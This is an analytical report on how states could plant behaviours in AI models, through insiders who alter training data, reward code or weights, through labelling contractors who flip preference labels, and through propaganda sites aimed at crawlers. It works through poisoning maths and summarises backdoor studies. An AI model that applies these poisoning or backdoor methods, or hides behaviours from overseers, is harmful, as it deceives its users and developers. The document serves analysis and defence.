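The CIA and BND could bring in a mathematician whose designs Crypto AG's engineers accepted. A government that doesn't control a foreign AI developer has to get such a person hired or recruit someone who already works there. The plan then works only if the insider alters the model's training without colleagues noticing, the change survives any later training, and the finished model does what the government wanted. Most of the public evidence concerns getting an insider in place, and it comes from cases of theft or surveillance, not altered models.

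### What different employees could change

An employee who prepares pretraining data could add documents, or loosen a filter so that text planted on the web gets through. Post-training staff work with much smaller datasets, in which each example has more influence. They could add written examples or reverse preference labels. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet this data less strictly than web data, because they expect attacks from outside and may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

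An insider could plant a behaviour less visibly by changing the reward definition, the rules by which a program or a second model scores outputs in reinforcement learning. Suppose a coding model earns a point whenever its code passes a set of tests. If an employee added a small bonus for using a particular encryption library with a flaw known only to the employee's handlers, the model would gradually learn to prefer that library. The training data would contain nothing odd, so to notice the change a colleague would have to read the scoring program and question the bonus.

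An engineer who maintains the computing systems could alter the training code or replace the stored weights with a copy poisoned elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about such a swap than about crude edits to the weights, such as adding random noise. Crude edits make the model's errors rise suddenly, which stands out against earlier saved copies. To make a convincing replacement, though, a state would need to start from the developer's own model, so stealing the weights could be the first step in tampering with them.

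A new system prompt would be the quickest change of all, but also the easiest to undo once someone noticed it.

Executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Junior researchers can't, but they handle the data and weights every day, and their work attracts less attention.

### Agents, recruits and false identities

A placed agent works for a state before applying for the job. The state chooses someone it trusts, but that person must pass a leading laboratory's interviews and may then wait years for a post with the right access. A recruited employee already has the post, and helps for money, out of conviction or because of a grievance. However, anyone the state approaches may report it. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes how OpenAI trains its staff to recognise such approaches, with the example of a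 friendly parent at a playground who keeps asking about work and turns out to be a spy.

Some employees may cooperate because a government can harm their relatives at home. China has used relatives to put pressure on people abroad. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign against a former Chinese official living in New Jersey. The organisers had flown his elderly father over from China to urge him to return. Their aim was to bring him home, not to obtain secrets. A coerced employee is a less dependable agent than a willing one, and might confess if the employer offered to help the family.

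Remote workers with false identities are the cheapest insiders for a state to place, because one office can apply for hundreds of jobs. But they rarely get the most sensitive work, and they have no physical access to the laboratory.

### The evidence that states can get in

Saudi Arabia recruited at least one Twitter employee, and probably two, in 2014 and 2015. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships in the Middle East, passed on private information about the kingdom's critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2022, a court sentenced him to 42 months in prison. Prosecutors accuse an engineer, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up data on more than 6,000 accounts. Western intelligence officials reportedly warned Twitter about him in late 2015. Twitter confronted him that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day.

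The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is weaker evidence of state recruitment than many accounts suggest. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Meanwhile, he was negotiating with one Chinese start-up and founding another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's badge at Google while Ding was in China, to make him appear to be in the office (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a notes app and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Google did not notice suspicious uploads until December 2023.

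In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The judge saw no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding applied to a Shanghai government talent programme in late 2023, but this was months after the copying covered by the charges.

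The judge sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). In October, the US government nevertheless sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against his conviction. The case shows that one employee could take secrets from a well-defended company for almost a year, but it does not show that China sent him.

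North Korea has placed workers on a much larger scale. In June 2025 the US Justice Department described schemes that used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 companies. Accomplices kept the company laptops at American addresses so the workers seemed to be in the United States. The main purpose was to earn wages for the regime, though one worker allegedly took export-controlled files from a California defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. KnowBe4, a security training company, hired one of these workers in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. It caught him because his new laptop began loading malware as soon as he received it.

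The most prominent suspected case of spying at an AI laboratory is unproven. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined in July 2025, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). A specialist team had found the recorder during a search for surveillance equipment (Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026)). Investigators also found questions about recording devices in a chatbot account associated with his wife, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device*.

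Prosecutors charged Alfozan with trying to intercept conversations, not with espionage. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character". As of mid-October, the government had not said whether he had acted alone or for a foreign state, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that he had improperly accessed weights or source code (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

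A recorder cannot alter a model, but its recordings might help someone who can. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study of how to protect research know-how, warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. If a meeting covered how a laboratory filters its training data, an intelligence service could use the recording to write poisoned web pages that pass the filter.

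States can clearly get people into large technology companies, but it is much less certain that they have got anyone into the small teams that train the leading models. Daily Sabah mentions a whistleblower who suggested, without offering evidence, that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Three people who altered software from inside

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, fired an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance said its commercial models were unaffected and dismissed rumours of a loss involving 8,000 chips. An anonymous online account, apparently from colleagues, claimed that he had tampered with code and saved models for about two months while they searched for bugs, and that he was eventually identified from logs. ByteDance has not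 published its evidence. If the account is right, an insider can disrupt training for weeks. However, the intern's tampering made experiments fail, which gave his colleagues a reason to investigate, whereas a model with a planted behaviour would train normally.

Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed within hours. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its code review. It promised to publish its prompts, monitor Grok's answers around the clock and stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It did not name the person responsible. That person changed what a widely used chatbot told people, but did it so clumsily that the change lasted less than a day.

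The person behind the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library, was more patient. Using the name Jia Tan, they began contributing to the project around the end of 2021. Other accounts, possibly run by the same people, complained that the sole maintainer was too slow and urged him to share control. Jia Tan was publishing official releases by 2023, and in February 2024 added a backdoor that could give its creator access to computers through their remote login software. The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March after investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Many researchers suspect a state was responsible, but nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

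People noticed all of these changes because of their side effects, but changes with less obvious effects may never become public. XZ Utils was also an open project with one overworked maintainer, whereas a laboratory knows who its employees are and can search their laptops. However, Freund could read the library's code, and nobody can read a model's weights in that way.

Examining the training data may not help much either. Banerjee and Aarne describe Phantom Transfer, an experiment in which a language model checked post-training data for poison. The model was told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it would produce, but still failed to remove the poisoned examples. In other experiments, models learned a backdoor by generalising from related examples, even though the data contained neither the trigger nor the unwanted behaviour. These results make undetected tampering plausible,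 but the researchers controlled the whole experiment and did not have to hide their work from colleagues.

### Whether the change would last and work

An insider who poisons pretraining data needs the effect to survive all of post-training. If the insider acts near the end of post-training, the effect has less training to survive, and experiments have found that some backdoors persist through later safety training. The insider must also tamper with the next model, unless the developer trains it on text generated by the compromised one, which Banerjee and Aarne think could pass on a secret loyalty.

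No public case shows a government using a planted behaviour successfully. Unlike an outsider who poisons web pages, an insider can test the model before release and correct mistakes, but every test leaves a record. The insider also has to predict how customers will use the model, because a reward that produces the intended behaviour in training may produce a more noticeable behaviour, or none, in ordinary use.

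Even if a single operation is unlikely to succeed, the threat can be more than negligible because a state can run several. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps had an even chance of success once the previous one had worked. One operation in sixteen would then succeed, and a state that ran ten independent operations would have about a 48 percent chance of at least one success. It would also risk exposure ten times, and one arrest might lead every laboratory to tighten its controls.

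### Security designed for theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the think tank RAND (2024), contains the best-known scheme for comparing laboratories' defences. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. The scheme groups attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each class with a security level that should probably stop it.

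| Attacker class | Who it includes | Security level needed |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
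| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | SL5 |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a laboratory at that level. SL3 adds an insider threat programme, requires several people to authorise sensitive access, and reduces the number of employees who can reach the weights. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware limits on how fast data can leave it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft, begins to set out requirements for the top level.

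RAND places insiders in OC3, but an employee who spies for a government may be harder to stop than that suggests. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it, so an OC4 operation can combine an insider's access with a state's hacking tools. SL3 might stop a resentful engineer acting alone but fail against the same engineer helped by an intelligence service.

RAND's levels also concern only theft, not attacks on a model's integrity such as poisoned training data. Banerjee and Aarne argue that no comparable framework exists for those attacks. Some of RAND's measures also help against tampering, but others, such as slowing and monitoring outgoing data, work because a thief has to take out a very large file. An insider who wants to tamper with a model only has to add a little data, which staff do as part of their normal work. The insider may even have permission to make the change,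 though not for that purpose.

Whether a government is involved also affects prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne believe the Economic Espionage Act covers tampering on behalf of a foreign government. Where no government is involved, prosecutors would probably rely on an American computer crime law, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has applied it to an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access. Ding's acquittal suggests that a link to a government can be hard to prove even when the theft is not.

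### Approval, records and their costs

Two-person approval prevents anyone from changing training data, reward programs or a live system prompt without a colleague's consent. It might well have stopped the Grok change if xAI had enforced it. It works less well against someone like Jia Tan, who becomes the trusted reviewer, and the reviewer needs the time and knowledge to question a plausible change. It would especially irritate researchers who run many small experiments a day.

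Signed data records make later tampering visible. When a team approves a dataset, software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and the approver signs it digitally. The developer checks the hash again before training. The same method can confirm that a service is running the approved weights. A signature can't reveal data that was already poisoned when it was approved, but it does identify the approver. Recording every step of training would give investigators much more evidence, but Banerjee and Aarne expect it to require impractical amounts of storage. Training also involves some randomness, so an auditor can't simply repeat a run and compare the results.

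A laboratory can also split the work on its data filters between teams so that no insider understands the whole system, or insert known bad examples to check that the filters still catch them. Splitting the work slows everyone down and may produce worse filters. It also gives more power to the few people who do understand the whole system. Banerjee and Aarne think drawbacks like these discourage companies from adopting many of the controls.

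Background checks work best against false identities and are much less useful against an employee who is recruited as an insider three years after being hired. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alfozan had studied at MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade. If the allegations against him are true, little in that history would have warned an employer.

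### Suspicion by nationality

Some American officials and advocates want to treat Chinese staff as a particular risk. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood's (2026) congressional testimony, cites an estimate that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in China. Mahmood argues that the National Intelligence Law leaves them little choice but to comply with Beijing's demands, though legal scholars disagree about how much the law requires. The percentage indicates how many people a government might try to pressure, not how many it has recruited. Mahmood also told Congress that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted Ding's thefts, which is hard to reconcile with what the judge later found.

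Excluding foreign hires would do laboratories serious harm. Dwoskin and colleagues quote a member of OpenAI's national security team who called these hires a "national strategic asset". Suspicion of foreign ties also harms innocent people. Under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, with hiding Chinese ties from NASA. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that the jury could not agree and that the judge acquitted him in 2021, finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive the agency. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported growing criticism that the department was pursuing people who had at worst broken minor administrative rules.

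Nationality is also a poor guide to who will cooperate. Abouammo, who spied for Saudi Arabia, was a citizen of the United States and Lebanon, and the North Korean workers posed as Americans when they applied. Openly distrusting employees from certain countries might help a foreign recruiter. It can create a grievance against the employer, which is one of the usual motives for cooperating, and an engineer whose family is under threat is less likely to report the threat to a company that already suspects people from her country. Approval rules and data records avoid this problem because they apply to everyone who can change a model.

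## Data-labelling contractors as a way into training

A laboratory can search its employees' laptops and require two people to approve every change, but it buys much of its post-training data from outside firms whose workers it doesn't know. A government could have its people sign up with one of these firms, which is much easier than getting them hired by a laboratory. Each of them would have far less influence than a laboratory employee, so the government would need to either place many of them or target a subject that few other contractors work on.

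### The labelling trade

Firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor pay people to write example answers, rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two. Hovde's *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (2025) estimates that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on such services. Some of the work is highly skilled. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes vendors hiring management consultants and designers to write the rubric that scores a model's slide decks during reinforcement learning. Whoever writes a rubric influences every output it scores, rather than the single comparison that a preference label affects.

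The workers are widely dispersed. Hovde's example, Sapien, is based in San Francisco but has labellers around the world, particularly in China. The Chinese government offers labelling firms low-interest loans and cheap offices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference labels often come from crowdworkers or contractors. The laboratory may know these workers only by their account numbers.

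This arrangement lets a government combine compulsion with infiltration. It could order a labelling firm on its own territory to alter the data it sells abroad, without the foreign laboratory knowing. Hovde thinks foreign suppliers are acceptable as long as they gain more from a good reputation than from supplying bad data for a government. But a government can change that calculation by covering the firm's losses, as the Americans did for the founder of Crypto AG.

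A government could also buy a stake in a labelling firm. When Meta paid $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025, some of Scale's other customers began to doubt its neutrality and looked for new suppliers. Hovde wants to require foreign investors to notify the US government whenever they buy into an American labelling firm. This would bring open purchases to the government's attention, but perhaps not those made through shell companies.

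### How labels become rewards

In the standard method, a developer uses preference labels to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answer a scores r_a and answer b scores r_b, the reward model's prediction is:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores predict that raters are equally likely to prefer either answer, and a much higher score for a predicts that they will almost certainly prefer a. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labels as well as possible. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores.

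Suppose a question concerns a border dispute. Answer a sets out both countries' claims, and answer b presents one country's claim as settled fact. Honest raters prefer answer a 90 percent of the time, so the reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or 2.20, between the two answers. Suppose dishonest raters then flip a random subset of the labels on this topic.

| Labels flipped | Share of labels preferring a | Learned gap |
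|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 |

When 30 percent of the labels are flipped, answer a still wins, but by a smaller margin, which other things that raters like, such as a confident tone, can more easily outweigh. The gap reaches zero when half the labels are flipped, and beyond that the training rewards the one-sided answer. If raters flipped only the labels that favour a, the gap would reach zero at 40 percent.

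If the topic makes up 1,000 of 200,000 comparisons, flipping 60 percent of its labels changes 600, or 0.3 percent of the total. The reward model's average accuracy would hardly change. At three minutes per comparison, one person could label all 600 in 30 hours.

The attacker would have difficulty getting the right 600 comparisons. If the labelling firm assigns comparisons at random, dishonest raters will see 60 percent of those on a topic only if they make up about 60 percent of the workforce. They have a much better chance where few people are qualified, as with a minority language, or where raters write their own prompts. The calculation also treats the topic as separate from other topics. A real reward model uses the same weights for all of them, so honest labels on other topics might partly counteract the flipped ones, or the effect of the flipped labels might spread to related questions.

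### Experiments with poisoned preferences

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied how a dishonest rater could plant a backdoor, a secret word that makes the model comply with any harmful request. They altered a public dataset in which the person who wrote each prompt also chose the better answer, and used it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the comparisons, or 212 conversations, reduced how often the reward model preferred the harmless answer when the secret word was present from 75 percent to 44 percent. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts held up even with 10 percent of the data poisoned, so a standard test would have missed the backdoor.

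Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot was much harder and required poisoning about 5 percent of the data, because the language model writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, which the rater cannot control. Smaller amounts were enough when the attack concerned a single harmful topic or the developer trained for longer.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, gave their attacker more power and used no trigger. They tried to make a model with 11 billion weights mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They added new comparisons, equal to 1 to 5 percent of the original number, with answers composed for the attack, and also put some of those answers among the written examples. In 18 of 24 attempts, at least a tenth of the model's top answers mentioned the subject in the intended tone, which was the threshold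 for success.

Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, almost every answer ended up containing it, while no attempt to plant criticism reached that rate. A government would not want praise in almost every answer, because people would quickly notice a chatbot that praised it even when giving a recipe. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that more targeted data might confine the behaviour to relevant prompts, but they did not test this.

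They also estimated that an attack through the reward model alone would probably work only if the language model already produced the desired mentions in more than about 5 percent of its answers, because reinforcement learning can't reward an answer the model never gives. A contractor who writes examples therefore has an advantage over one who only ranks answers.

Newer experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs on two small open-weight models with 10 percent of the comparisons poisoned. One of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, favoured the attacker's answer in 1.3 percent of the poisoned pairs before training and 99.6 percent after. But the preference carried over only partly to the models' answers to new prompts. One possible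 reason is that DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily make it likely to write the higher-ranked one.

The theory is less settled. In a simplified form of DPO, each flipped label pushes the training by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026). An attacker who knew the whole dataset could then calculate in advance which flips would have the most effect. In an ordinary neural network the push changes during training, and a contractor would rarely see the rest of the data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds comparisons may need a great many of them. But *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), which analyses such attacks, says nobody yet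 knows whether results for simplified models apply to models in general.

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. The researchers also gave themselves a share of the training data, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### Open documents, rented accounts and a breach

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI was keeping project instructions in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Reporters read thousands of pages about work for Meta, Google and xAI, along with contractors' personal details. Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents. Edit access could have been more serious than the leak, because a few altered lines of instructions might have led hundreds of honest raters to reward the wrong answers. There is no public evidence that anyone altered the documents or that a state was involved. Scale said it was investigating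 and disabled public sharing.

Journalists have also found people selling and renting verified labelling accounts in online groups. The buyer works under the name of someone who has passed the checks, often from a country where the firm doesn't offer the job. North Korean workers have got remote jobs at American companies in much the same way. Unlike the people who could read Scale's documents, someone with a rented account can alter the data directly by submitting labels. The usual motive seems to be pay, and no public report links the trade to a government. The known harm is careless work. Inc. magazine reported in 2025 that Scale had struggled to keep out contributors who submitted junk on a Google project.

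The Mercor breach of 2026 began when hackers put malicious code into an update of LiteLLM, an open-source library the company used to connect programs to AI models. Mercor confirmed that the attack had affected it, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). On 30 March a group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of data, including source code and video interviews with experts. Kannegieter observes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the alleged asking price of $1 million was less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day.

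Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The companies feared the files would reveal how they train their models, though Kannegieter notes that outsiders did not know how much of that information the hackers had.

The hackers apparently copied data, and no public report suggests that they changed any. They also have no known link to a state. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* describes the attribution as murky and says the evidence points to a group called TeamPCP, despite the Lapsus$ claim. Kannegieter calls the hackers an independent cybercrime group. Banerjee and Aarne expect tampering to earn far less than theft or ransomware, so criminals would have had little reason to tamper with the data. A government could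 still have bought a copy to help it disguise poisoned examples.

### Checking people who may be working together

Labelling firms check for careless work in several ways, and each works less well against raters who coordinate.

A firm can give the same comparison to three people and take the majority view. If a tenth of a large workforce is dishonest and the firm assigns work at random, dishonest raters will form a majority only 2.8 percent of the time. This is strong protection, but it triples the cost. If 60 percent of the people qualified for a topic are dishonest, however, they will form a majority about 65 percent of the time, so the vote slightly increases their influence. One person with several rented accounts can have the same effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that even honest raters provide less independent evidence than their number suggests if shared working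 conditions push them all the same way.

Firms also slip in items with known answers and drop the people who get them wrong. Dishonest raters can pass by answering honestly on everything except their target topic. A firm could add known-answer items on that topic, but many preference questions, and most political ones, have no agreed answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) identifies this as a basic obstacle to monitoring raters and reports that noise exceeds 20 percent in many preference datasets. A modest number of deliberately flipped labels could easily pass for ordinary disagreement.

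Removing inconsistent raters can also cause problems. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent people from existing datasets reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. They studied honest raters who lacked settled opinions, not saboteurs. But saboteurs working from a script would be unusually consistent, so a filter like this might remove honest raters and keep the saboteurs.

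A laboratory can send the same comparisons to two vendors and look for topics on which their answers differ. This would probably catch a single compromised firm, unless both firms had hired the same people. But it can't identify the cause of a difference, since raters in India and the United States may honestly disagree about a border dispute. The laboratory would still have to decide whose answers to use.

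Some defences limit what a dishonest rater can do even if the laboratory never identifies the rater. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, which would stop the person ranking from choosing the topic or planting a trigger in the prompt. Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend getting the written examples and the reward model's data from different sources. In their experiment, a reward model trained on clean data rarely chose the planted answers until they made up most of the language model's output. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes training methods that tolerate a limited number of flipped labels. A laboratory could also test the finished reward model on pairs of answers about sensitive subjects. In the border example, a laboratory that checked for a negative gap would easily find it.

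### American data in Chinese models

The same trade gives Americans access to the training of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China found in a joint report of November 2026 that American firms "are helping supply the data that trains PRC models". Both committees have Republican chairmen (Yeni Safak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). The committees object that the data strengthens a rival, not that anyone has tampered with it.

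ChinaTalk identified at least nine American vendors that sell to Chinese laboratories. It saw data showing that Mercor had sold software engineering training environments, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards, to Alibaba. It also relays reports that Surge AI has supplied Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. An investigation by Forbes also named Ant Group and ByteDance among the buyers, according to Forbes BiH's summary, *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*.

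The widely quoted total of about $500 million a year is fairly uncertain. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two labelling entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure, which they based on estimates from Tencent and ByteDance executives. According to Forbes figures repeated in Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring Chinese revenue, and Mercor, whose revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion, earned about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from China. Together, that would be about $90 million a year. The rest must come from Surge AI, Turing and smaller vendors, or the total is too high.

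The US government could in principle use these sales to plant behaviours in Chinese models. Its powers to demand secret assistance don't obviously cover this, because they are mainly for collecting information. But a vendor might help voluntarily, particularly if it wants government work. Townhall reports that one vendor, Surge AI, has worked with the Air Force and the Army. No public evidence suggests that any agency has asked a vendor to plant behaviours.

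A vendor that agreed would have to keep the altered data away from its American customers. Vendors sell many of these standard datasets to several laboratories, and Chinese buyers reportedly prefer the ones that American laboratories already use, because they know those work. The vendor would therefore need a separate version for China, which a Chinese laboratory could detect if it obtained an American customer's copy and compared the two. Much of the material on sale teaches coding, finance and other professional skills, so an altered dataset would be better suited to making a model write exploitable code than to changing its political opinions.

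## Publishing content for AI crawlers to collect

Anyone can publish a web page for a crawler to collect, whereas a labelling contractor has to win a laboratory's business before it can supply data. Publishing pages is the cheapest way for a government to try to influence a foreign model, and it is easy to deny because governments publish propaganda anyway. Claims about how well it works often go further than the evidence supports, largely because people confuse two effects.

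### Found in a search or learned in training

Russian propaganda sites have falsely claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. If a user asks a chatbot with a search tool whether this is true, the chatbot may find one of those sites, copy the text into the model's input and base its answer on it. This does not change the model's weights. Another user may get a different answer if the search ranks other pages higher, and the operator can end the effect by blocking the sites.

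Training takes much longer. A crawler copies the page into an archive, and months later a developer downloads the archive, filters it and trains a model on what remains. If the story passes the filters, it changes the model's weights very slightly. The chatbot might then repeat the story without searching, and blocking the sites would no longer help. The story could also reach other developers' models if they train on this model's outputs.

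*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council think tank's research group DFRLab, claims that only retraining a model from scratch can remove planted content. That seems too strong, since a developer can train a finished model further on corrected answers, though they would need to know which answers to correct.

Different tests detect the two effects:

| Test | What a positive result shows | What remains unknown |
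|---|---|---|
| Question a chatbot with search on | The service repeats or cites planted pages | Whether the weights contain the claim |
| Question the model with search off | The weights produce the claim | Which text taught it |
| Look for the page in a public web archive | Developers could have trained on it | Whether any did |
| Give a model the start of a text and see if it completes the rest | The text was probably in the training data | Whether the model would assert the claim when asked |
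| Train copies of a model with and without the text | The text causes the difference | Whether commercial training has the same effect |

The best-known tests of Russian influence are all of the type in the first row.

### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed a network of at least 193 pro-Russian websites in February 2024 and named it Portal Kombat. The sites automatically reposted material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin social media accounts, and published almost nothing original. VIGINUM treated the network as a campaign aimed at the public in Western countries. Most people now call it the Pravda network, after the Russian word for truth, which appears in many of the sites' addresses.

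A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network "appears to be set up to flood large-language models with pro-Kremlin content", a tactic the group calls LLM grooming. The group counted 182 domains and subdomains aimed at at least 74 countries and regions, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. It estimated from a sample that they publish at least 3.6 million articles a year.

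The network may well be aimed at AI models, but the evidence is mostly indirect, and no public document from its operators shows this. Few people seem to read the sites, and The Decoder cites traffic data that put one of them at under 1,000 visitors a day. DFRLab reports that the English-language site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect, but ordinary websites also do this to attract search engines. The operators may also be paid by volume or want to impress a sponsor, since Russian propagandists often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

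In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33 percent of their answers, according to Meduza (2025). Several of the chatbots searched the web, and NewsGuard itself wrote about the data that chatbots retrieve, so the figure is weak evidence that the stories had affected any model's weights. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) first reported the figure, which soon became the standard evidence that Russia had corrupted Western models. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, for example, presents it as a result of poisoned training data.

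### Why other tests found lower rates

In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They repeated each prompt four times per chatbot in each city, for 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 percent, linked to a Pravda site, and almost all of these came from Copilot. Only four of those used the link to support the claim. Most of the others called the claim unverified or tied it to disinformation, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

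Part of the disagreement comes from the prompts. NewsGuard did not publish its full set. According to the Al Jazeera opinion piece *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were meant to provoke falsehoods or presented them as fact. Alyukov and colleagues used five of NewsGuard's prompts, five about obscure claims in Pravda stories, such as claims about laboratories in Armenia, and three about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked. Of the 34 links to Pravda, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from the prompts about obscure claims, and none from the prompts about well-known claims.

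Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have published little about, so a search finds mostly unreliable sources. They argue that if Pravda had thoroughly corrupted the models, its links should have appeared for all types of prompt.

Scoring also affects these rates. Critics say NewsGuard counted answers that warned the user a claim was unverified. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* would have reported a rate of about 12 percent if it had counted every answer that either supported a claim or linked to Pravda for any reason. That is still well below NewsGuard's 33 percent, so the choice of prompts and chatbots probably accounts for much of the gap.

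The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, found an intermediate rate in October 2025. It asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and about 18 percent of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. Such sources appeared in roughly a tenth of answers to neutral questions and a quarter of answers to questions that asked for support for a pro-Russian view. The institute counted Russian state media as well as covert sites, and an answer can cite either without agreeing with it. Its finding is therefore compatible with that of the Harvard journal's study, in which 5 percent of answers supported falsehoods.

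Chatbots' answers can also change within months. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) published an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false claims, including the one about Truth Social, and linked to fact-checkers.

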